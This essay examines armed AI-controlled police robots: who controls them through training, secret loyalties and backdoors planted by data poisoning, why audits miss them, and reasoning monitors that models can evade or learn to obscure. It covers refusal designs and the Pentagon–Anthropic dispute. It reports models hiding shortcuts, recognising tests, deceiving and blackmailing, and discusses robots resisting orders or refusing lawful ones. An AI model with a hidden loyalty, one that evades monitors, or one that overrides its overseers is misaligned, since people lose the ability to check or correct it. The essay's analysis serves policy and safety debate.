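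In 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German political prisoner living in the West, took two SM-70s off the fence and gave one to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. East German agents shot him dead when he went back for a third. Although getting an SM-70 was extremely dangerous, anyone who had one could find out exactly what it would do.

### When software picks the target

Suppose police put an armed robot at a stadium gate to stop people carrying petrol bombs. A supervisor chooses the gate and the hours, but engineers chose the images used to train the software to recognise petrol bombs, so they help determine whether the robot reacts to a man with a water bottle and a rag. A government could later ask the engineers to add images of people carrying a particular flag, and after the next update the robots at every gate would treat those people as targets.

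An inspector could not find the rule by taking this robot apart, because training has spread the rule across millions of numbers. He could run the software on thousands of scenes and count its errors. That would give him a reliable error rate for similar scenes, but he would learn little about situations he had not thought of, and he would have to repeat the test after each update.

### "Restore order in the square"

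Suppose a minister orders 200 robots to deal with 5,000 people singing in a square. The order leaves unclear whether the people have to leave or only stop blocking the tram lines, how long the robots should ask before they push, and whether they may use gas with children in the front row. A police commander would decide these things from the law, his experience and his guess about what the minister would defend in public. A robot would decide them from its training, so its trainers would have made many of the minister's decisions in advance without knowing anything about this square.

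Developers already set limits of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes three layers of safeguards (semantic, physical and operational) for robots controlled by Gemini models. A police force that used a model with such safeguards would be accepting the developer's judgment about what its robots may do.

The minister could still lie to a model that obeyed the law. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less information than people about their circumstances and to be easier to fool, since someone could give them false reports of recent events or train them on false claims. A robot's camera would show that nobody in the square was holding hostages. But if the official report invented a bombing across town, the robot would have no relatives there to tell it the truth, as a soldier might.

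The robots could also do serious harm while trying to follow the order. They might block three exits and push the crowd toward the fourth, where people could be crushed even if no robot fired a weapon.

A machine more capable than its overseers might avoid the crush, but they would struggle to check its plans. It might recommend closing two bridges and releasing a particular prisoner, and the minister would have to trust that this would calm the city. If its plans kept working, he would probably stop asking for reasons. He would still be legally in command, but he would be approving plans he did not understand. If its trainers had failed to give it the goals they intended, nobody would really control it.

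### Control moves to whoever can change the model

More intelligent machines do not always need fewer people. The SM-70, a tripwire-triggered mine on the East German border fence, fired without an operator, but it could guard only one stretch of fence. More intelligence lets a few people direct many machines through tasks that change from hour to hour. They can also give shorter orders, which leaves more for the machine to interpret. Control therefore shifts from the person who gives the orders to the people who train and update the model.

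Police academies shape how officers interpret orders too, but retrained officers would remember their earlier training and could tell a newspaper about the change.

If a police force rents a model, the supplier's engineers have this power, and a foreign government might be able to pressure them. If the force runs an open-weight model on its own computers, a small technical unit inside the ministry has the power. This protects the country from a foreign supplier, but a ruler could pressure his own technicians more easily than a supplier's engineers.

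The trainers are also handing some of their work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures the companies have published. AI agents write more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. By August 2026 they were leading 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. The software flags only one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all records.

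This alone does not prove that oversight is poor, since much of the activity is presumably routine, and banks do not have people read every card payment either. But the monitors are AI systems too, and a monitor with the same fault as the system it watches might miss the record that matters. People still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry about a cycle in which a flawed system trains a more capable successor with the same flaw. They report that leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. A ministry that bought robots after that might find that nobody at the supplier could explain the model's behavior.

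Outsiders might also seize control of a whole fleet by breaking into the system that updates it, whereas stealing a remote-operated robot gives a thief only that one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI models, running without their public safeguards, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. However, a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A police force could reduce the danger by keeping its robots off any network, but then it could not recall them remotely if something went wrong. An intelligent robot might give some protection by questioning an order to attack a police station, but not if the intruder had replaced its model.

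### How a machine could have a hidden master

The owner of a machine with a singular loyalty may know about it or even have asked for it, but a secret loyalty is hidden from the owner. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering. One is bias toward a country or party in a model's answers, which ordinary tests can find fairly easily. The other is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to help its hidden master in any situation.

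Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes secret loyalties as varying by degree. A loyalty can become active in a few circumstances or many, and the model can then take one fixed action or choose for itself what to do.

A backdoor in police robots might make them ignore anyone wearing a green armband, so that a party's thugs could beat protesters in front of them. Robots with a full secret loyalty might behave properly for years, then protect one candidate's headquarters on the night of a disputed election and be slow to reach the other's, with a plausible reason for each delay.

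Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to benefit from an AI's secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. Today he would need a team of engineers to build a secretly loyal system, and any of them might reveal it. If AI did the company's research, he could have AI do this work too. He could then tell the first loyal system to make the next one loyal, and so on until a later one controlled robots that an army or police force had bought. The first step would be the hardest because the company's other models might notice and oppose it, while at later steps the company's own systems would be helping him.

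Someone without access to the company would have to tamper with its models' training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. They judged that current models were not yet capable of a sophisticated secret loyalty but might be soon.

A deployed model can give one person's views special weight. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior may not have been deliberate and is far from secretly advancing that person's interests, but a police force would want to know about it before putting such a model in charge of a riot squad.

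### Why tests might miss it

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an older open-weight model, to encourage violence or sabotage if a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

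The researchers then tried to find the loyalty with five methods, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. None found anything when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when he also knew what activated this one. When he knew which politician the model served but not what activated the loyalty, the best result for any method on any model was 17%, and many attempts still found nothing.

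Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model rated how worrying 100 random samples from each dataset were. When one in eight samples was poisoned, five of the seven that got the highest rating were poisoned. When only one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was, which might still be enough to start an investigation.

These were small models with a crude loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' internal workings. A skilled attacker could hide a loyalty better, while a well-equipped inspector could search more thoroughly. An attacker might also be able to hide a loyalty in training data that looks harmless. Live Science describes experiments in which one model passed its preferences, and even harmful tendencies, to another through data such as number sequences. This worked only between similar models, so inspectors have a reason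 to use checking software from an unrelated company.

### Why detection might still work

A secret loyalty has to serve someone, so inspectors can start by listing likely masters. For police robots, the obvious suspects are the president, the interior minister, the supplier's chief executive and a few foreign governments. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible master with each plausible activating condition, though they warn that a broad search would take too much computing power. A short list might be manageable. Testing ten suspects under 50 conditions, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 10,000 trials, which a national police force could probably run in simulation. Inspectors would still have to think of the right condition, and they would need an untampered model for comparison because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal.

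Davidson and colleagues add that inspectors could study the patterns inside the model as it works, and that building in a secret loyalty might require unusual training that would be easy to spot in the data. But companies might refuse access, citing national security or trade secrets, and the inspectors' AI tools might be weaker than the company's. So a country could have good methods for finding secret loyalties and still miss one in its police robots.

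### Can overseers read a model's intentions?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so overseers can read it, whereas police chiefs have no such record of their officers' thinking. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions alone. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, which gives some hope of overseeing machines more capable than their overseers.

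A model may need to write down its intermediate steps to succeed at hard tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) cautions that this shows only that the written steps contain the information, and people might still be unable to understand them. In practice, models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human writing.

Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an error in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning, and the model learned to mention its shortcuts less often without learning to stop taking them. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with cheating became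 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

A police force might cause the same problem for political reasons. Suppose a robot's log records that a crowd is peaceful and that the robot is advancing only because it was ordered to. A ministry that had to give such logs to a court might ask the supplier to train the robots not to write such things. The robots might then advance on peaceful crowds as before, and the court would have less evidence.

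Models can also conceal their reasoning without such training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google's model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. It is also much more aware of being tested than earlier models. In a passage he quotes, the model considers hijacking a compiler, a tool that turns code into a working program, and decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It is hard to know from this how the model would act if it expected nobody to find out.

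More realistic tests help only partly. The UK AI Security Institute built a test environment that models could not reliably tell from real use, but when asked, the models could still recognize alignment tests from the tasks themselves. A riot robot might similarly recognize an exercise because nobody would normally ask it to choose between obeying a minister and obeying a court.

Developers could once also take confidence from their models not being capable enough to deceive them. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argued that a model that failed its tests of these abilities was very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, and applied this argument to the Gemini models of the time. Mowshowitz quotes Google's more recent statement that, without safeguards, it could not rule out Argon approaching the threshold for undermining or evading human oversight. As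 a model's abilities grow, its failure to deceive its overseers becomes weaker evidence of safety, because it may be capable of deception it has not yet attempted.

Some audits have already missed serious problems. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing had not warned it of such severe misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests also failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expresses doubt that current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year after the post.

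Written reasoning would probably be most useful for police robots when there is time to produce it. Software that plans how to clear a square could write pages of reasoning that an officer or a court could read. A robot deciding within half a second whether to fire could write very little, and nobody could read it in time to intervene.

### Safer or more dangerous to hold?

The case for intelligent machines is strongest when they are compared with simple ones. An SM-70 fired at whoever touched the wire, and anyone who has the controller can use a remote-operated robot. A machine that understood the law could recognize that an order to shoot people for singing was unlawful. If its designers had built it to refuse such orders, it would be much less useful to a thief or a coup plotter.

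The main objection is that a buyer might not be able to tell this machine from one that behaved lawfully only during tests. Even if the machine were genuine on delivery, an update could change it. A hidden loyalty or a flaw could also do more damage in a more capable machine. Davidson and colleagues take this danger very seriously but believe that audits, strong security and several independent suppliers could reduce it substantially. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether inspection will improve as fast as the machines do, and whether inspectors will get the access they need.

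The effect of intelligence also depends on who holds the machine. A dictator who controls the training could make the machine obey unlawful orders without losing its skill at planning, so greater intelligence would mostly make it more dangerous to his subjects. A democracy with independent inspectors might benefit from a machine that can apply the law. But on present evidence, no inspector could give it much assurance about how such a machine would behave in a real constitutional crisis. Until that changes, a democracy that insists on arming robots would be safer with remote-operated ones and many operators, even if the operators sometimes made worse decisions than software would.

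## Should an armed machine be able to refuse an order?

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The builders of an armed robot must decide whether it may also refuse an order, on what grounds, and what it should do after refusing.

### One order, four designs

Suppose 3,000 people are sitting in a square to protest an election result. The city banned the gathering, but this morning a court lifted the ban and declared the assembly lawful. Nobody has been violent. At six in the evening, the interior minister orders 200 armed robots to clear the square by force within the hour.

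A robot built to obey its commander checks that the order came from the minister and then advances. The court's ruling makes no difference unless the minister changes his mind. This design is attractive because everyone knows beforehand what the robots will do and who ordered it. The robots would also stop when the minister told them to, while angry officers might not.

A law-following robot compares the order with the court's ruling, concludes that the police may not break up the gathering by force, and refuses. The minister could still use it for other work, such as directing traffic around the square or keeping counter-demonstrators away.

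A robot that uses its own moral judgment would probably refuse too, because it would consider hurting people who are sitting down wrong. But it might also refuse if the court had upheld the ban, or clear the square in defiance of the court if it came to believe that the protest would start a civil war. Either way, it would be acting on values its developers gave it, and nobody in the country could appeal its decision.

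A robot built to halt and refer the order would send it to a second authority, such as a duty judge who does not answer to the minister. The robot would only have to recognize that the order needs approval, as any order to use force on a gathering would, without working out who was right. The judge would read his colleague's ruling and refuse approval. This works less well if nobody can reach the judge, or if the minister has only recently appointed him. If no answer comes, the robot can safely hold back from a peaceful crowd, but people could die if it waited while someone was shooting. Designers would therefore need an exception for immediate threats to life, which a minister could exploit by falsely reporting a gunman.

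The table shows what each robot would probably do with the same order and the same peaceful crowd if the legal situation changed.

| Situation | Obeys the commander | Follows the law | Uses its own moral judgment | Halts and refers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court has declared the assembly lawful | Clears the square | Refuses | Probably refuses | Waits, and the judge says no |
| Two courts disagree about the ban | Clears the square | Depends on how it reads the law | Probably refuses | Waits for the judge to decide |
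| A valid new law bans all protests | Clears the square | Clears it, within the legal limits on force | May refuse | Waits, and the judge probably approves |
| The minister sends a forged ruling that restores the ban | Clears the square | Clears it unless it detects the forgery | Probably refuses | Waits, and the judge may spot the forgery |

Moral judgment does well here partly because the crowd is peaceful in every row. But a robot whose developers sympathized with a militia might refuse a lawful order to remove the militia from a polling station.

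### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for the second design. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals, the people or bodies they work for, but only within the law. They should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper is about software that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, but its argument applies easily to a robot that takes orders from a minister.

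A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The second refusal matters because a minister's lawful order could still lead to illegal acts. If he told the robots to reopen the tram line by eight, a robot that pursued only that result might gas the people sitting on the tracks.

O'Keefe and colleagues call AI agents that would break the law for their principals "AI henchmen", and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny than one staffed by people. An official who receives an illegal order may fear prison or disgrace, or think the order is wrong. An AI system that only tries to do what its principal wants has none of these reasons to refuse, so its designers would have to give it one.

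*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) briefly gives reasons for using law rather than morality to limit a machine's obedience. Laws passed by a democracy are a more legitimate constraint than the moral views of a company's engineers. They come from a limited set of written sources, they are usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disagreements about them. There is no comparable list of moral principles that nearly everyone accepts.

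Older proposals for law-following machines required programmers to translate each legal rule into code, which is hopeless for a rule like "use no more force than necessary". O'Keefe and colleagues think this obstacle is largely gone, because current models can read ordinary legal language and reason about it with some reliability. Models can also search for new rulings and consult a lawyer in hard cases. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

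American law on police force depends heavily on what is reasonable, and models seem to judge this much as people do. In a study described in the workshop report, human jurors and models judged whether someone was negligent in skipping a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, contrary to what most legal scholars recommend. Other studies found cases where models and people differed.

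These results show that models can often apply the law to the facts stated in an exam question. A robot in the square would have to establish the facts itself, including whether the crowd was peaceful and whether the ruling was still in force. The tests are also a better guide for some countries than for others, because a robot that applies American law well might do much worse with the law of a small state.

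Even a fairly accurate robot could refuse too often. Suppose it judges correctly 95% of the time whether an order is lawful, and one order in 1,000 is unlawful. Out of 1,000 orders, it would probably refuse the unlawful one but also wrongly refuse about 50 lawful ones. A police force would soon stop using such a robot. Designers could reduce the problem by having it refuse only clearly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a person, which would combine the second and fourth designs.

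### When the law is unclear, unjust or based on a lie

In a real crisis, the minister would probably appeal the ruling and claim emergency powers, and the higher court might not sit until morning. The robot would then need a way to interpret disputed law. The workshop report discusses whether such a system should follow the words of a statute or what lawmakers were trying to achieve, a question on which judges disagree. One suggestion is for the system to predict what a court would decide. That should work for common disputes with many precedents, but few courts have ruled on clearing a square after a disputed election. And if a ruler had filled the courts with his allies, an accurate prediction would favor him.

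A clear law can also be a terrible one. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and a law-following robot would have helped too. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law is not a complete guide to moral behavior. Their design protects people better against a ruler who breaks the law than against one who changes it first. A government with a large enough majority could ban protests by statute and send law-following robots to enforce the ban the next day. It would at least have to pass the law in public, which would give its opponents some warning and the courts a chance to strike it down.

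False information is a danger for any robot that does not simply obey. The minister could lie about the crowd, and a gang that got a fake court order into the system might make police robots stand aside during a robbery. Courts could sign their rulings electronically so that robots could detect forgeries, but a signature would not expose a false report about the crowd. Referring the minister's order to a judge helps only if the judge has some other way to learn what is happening in the square.

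Some scholars at the workshop worried about machines that obeyed the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A robot that treated every parking rule as seriously as the law against murder might refuse to stop in a no-parking zone to help someone who had been stabbed. A robot might also learn prejudices about whose orders to trust. It might refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman, because it had learned that men commit more violent crime.

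Critics of law-following AI raise a more basic doubt about whether developers can make legal obedience last. They accept that the law could give machines duties without the full rights of a person, as it already does for some other actors. But in experiments, capable models have deceived and even blackmailed people without being asked to do harm, and have sometimes overridden explicit prohibitions. A model might therefore obey the law during tests and break it once it expected less supervision. The ministry's robots would then be certified as lawful, which might help the ministry in court but would not protect the people in the square.

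These critics propose tests to catch such a model, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model sees itself, and monitoring after it enters service. The tests will be difficult to build because models can often distinguish tests from real use. The criticism also applies to the other designs, but it is most serious for those that rely on the model's own judgment. A simple electronic lock that opens only with a judge's code would be easier to check.

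### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies already publish rules on when their models should refuse. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

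In the square, a minister who overrode a court to protect a disputed election result would fail at least the first two tests. Claude should therefore refuse, but on grounds broader than the law. The constitution is closer to the third design than the second, although Anthropic limits how Claude may act on its judgment. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, resist being shut down or retrained, or otherwise undermine legitimate human oversight of AI.

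OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. A robot running such a model would presumably follow the minister's order unless it crossed one of OpenAI's boundaries or conflicted badly enough with the other values.

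The two companies may differ less in practice than this suggests, since both set limits that a customer cannot remove and want people to stay in control. But neither document was written for a police robot. OpenAI's covers the models behind its products and its service for developers. Anthropic's covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A government that bought a special version could not assume the published rules applied. The documents also describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but models that refused dangerous requests in chat have often carried them out when they controlled a robot arm.

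### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic's remaining limits on military use. The case was about war and surveillance, but it is the best evidence so far of how a government reacts when a supplier will not let it use a machine as it likes. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains much of the public record.

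US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

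Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a separate reason for each exception in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement on February 26, 2026, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A more reliable model could therefore remove the objection to weapons, but not the one to surveillance.

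Neither exception mentions policing. If a police force had used Claude to control tear-gas drones over a march, that would not have been lethal warfare, and it would not necessarily have involved mass surveillance.

Two incidents made Pentagon officials doubt that they could depend on Claude. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

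On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

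Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

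Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked part of the government's action in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no sign that Anthropic would do this. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon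 could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Some reports wrongly said that Henderson wrote the majority opinion.

The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted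 that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for limits on AI, and acted against it only after it rejected the contract term.

Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive tampering, not safety limits a company openly builds into its own product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying she could not agree that Congress intended this.

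The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic could enforce its limits by training them into the model, and that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

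Both descriptions can be true. A supplier with no access to robots already in service can still decide what the next model will refuse. Such a company cannot stop a police crackdown halfway through, but its engineers may have decided months earlier whether the robots would take part.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to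 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both rulings stand, and Claude remains excluded from Pentagon work.

### Should a company be able to say no?

The government argues that elected leaders should decide what a military or police machine does. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut his funding or change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A company's ban on a use of force seems to add nothing if the law already forbids that use, and if the law allows it, the company is overruling the people whom voters chose. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

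A commander also has to know in advance whether a machine will work. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" when it was needed. If a model wrongly refuses a lawful order, every copy may do so at once. A police chief who sends robots to protect a mosque from a mob needs to be sure that they will not stop at the gate because an engineer made them too cautious about crowds. The company that makes the robots could also have bad values, and its owner might even sympathize with the mob.

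Katsas acknowledged the opposing risk that AI models without limits might hallucinate targets for lethal force, but he held that the president and the secretary must balance the two.

This argument is strong against a company that forbids lawful uses of its machine, but I think it is much weaker against a machine that refuses unlawful orders. A minister gets his authority from the law, and the same law gives a court the power to overrule him. If he orders robots to break up an assembly that a court has declared lawful, he can't claim that refusing him would defeat democracy. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a robot that refused only unlawful orders would have met its stated demand.

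It is hard to settle who should decide whether an order is lawful when it arrives. The Pentagon would want its own lawyers to decide, but a robot that waited for their approval would not restrain anyone who controlled those lawyers. A robot that judged for itself would sometimes refuse lawful orders. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that risk might be enough to exclude the robot's supplier too, because the majority considered what a supplier does to its product, not its reasons.

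A legislature could answer much of the government's objection by writing the rules on refusal itself. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in such settings to be legally required to follow the law, so elected lawmakers would set the limits instead of a company. A statute could, for example, require every armed police robot to refer any order to use force on an assembly to a judge. Engineers would still have to train the robots to follow the statute, and their choices would affect how the robots behave, but an inspector could compare that behavior with a public rule.

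Companies would still be free to refuse a contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company's refusal threatens elected government less than a machine that fails once it is in service, because officials learn of the refusal before they depend on the machine. But it also protects the public less, because a minister who wanted obedient riot robots could look for another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others.

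### Refusing and resisting

A robot ordered to clear a public square can refuse by stopping and telling its commander that it will not do it, while still letting him switch it off, retrain it or send it back to the factory. He can then send human officers instead. They may obey, but he has to ask them, so the refusal restores some of the dependence on other people that robots would otherwise remove.

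A robot might go further and resist, by blocking the officers, disabling the other robots, lying about its position or arresting the minister. Some of this could save lives in the square. But the robot would be using force or deception against the government based on its own judgment, and the people it had overruled might be unable to correct it. The soldiers in Madagascar who protected protesters in 2025 also took over the government. A fleet of robots might do the same and be much harder to remove.

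Mistakes also do less harm when a robot can only refuse. If a robot misreads a court ruling and stops, the police lose time and may have to send officers, but if it disarms the police because of the same mistake, it could start the conflict that disarming them was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to let robots refuse some orders but never resist, which is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude.

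The distinction between refusing an order and working against a commander is harder to apply when a robot is already carrying out a task. If it stops while officers are sheltering behind it from gunfire, its refusal could get them killed. Designers could make it finish protecting people before it withdrew from anything else. Telling a court about an unlawful order also falls between refusing and working against the commander. A robot that secretly leaked the order to a newspaper would be working against its commander, but one that automatically sent every refused order to a judge, as a public law required, would only be following the law.

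The case is harder if the minister responds to the refusal by sending armed thugs to beat people in the square and ordering the robots to stay out. The robots' ordinary duty is to protect people from attack, but to do that here they would have to defy a direct order and use force. A human officer ought to intervene. As long as nobody can reliably check a robot's judgment, I would still lean toward having it stand still and alert human police and the courts, even though people would sometimes die as a result.

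If robots made up the whole police force, they could gain political power just by refusing orders. A fleet that refused every order from one party and obeyed the other would decide who governed. It could also bargain by offering to return to work if the government changed a policy. A country could guard against this by keeping enough human officers to police the country without the robots, and by allowing refusals only on grounds set out in advance.

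The minister may replace the robots' model with one that obeys, so how much protection refusal gives depends on how long the replacement takes. The district court found that the Pentagon could not update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it before use. A minister whose robots refused an order could not have completed that process within an hour. He could replace the model much faster if his technicians had an open-weight model they could retrain themselves, or if they had prepared an obedient version before the election.

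## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a machine?

When a police officer wrongly shoots someone, the family knows whom to sue and a prosecutor knows whom to charge, even if neither succeeds. But an autonomous robot can kill a person without anyone having decided to shoot.

A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to assign responsibility. Late one night, a caller tells the police in a US city that a man is waving a gun in a supermarket parking lot. A commander sends an armed patrol robot. In the control room, a supervisor is watching 12 robots and can stop any of them by pressing a button. The man takes out his phone to film the robot, which classifies the phone as a pistol and shoots him dead a second and a half later. The supervisor is looking at another screen at the time. One company built the robot, and another trained the model that runs it.

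### Six possible defendants

The law is fairly simple when an officer controls the robot remotely. After the Dallas killing, the Future of Life Institute published a legal comment saying that liability was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself. The ACLU agrees that the choice of weapon generally does not change the constitutional test.

In the parking lot, nobody pulled a trigger, and everyone the family might blame can point to someone else.

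| Defendant | What the family or a prosecutor would have to prove | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | He could have stopped the robot and carelessly failed to | He had a second and a half, and 11 other robots to watch |
| Commander | He knew, or should have known, that the robot was likely to shoot the wrong person | The department had approved it for such calls, and the caller reported a gun |
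| Police force | Its own policy or custom caused the killing | Its policy was to shoot only at real threats |
| Robot maker | The design, the manufacture or the warnings were defective | It disclosed the error rate and built what the police asked for |
| Model developer | It trained or tested the model carelessly | The maker altered the model or used it for something the contract forbade |
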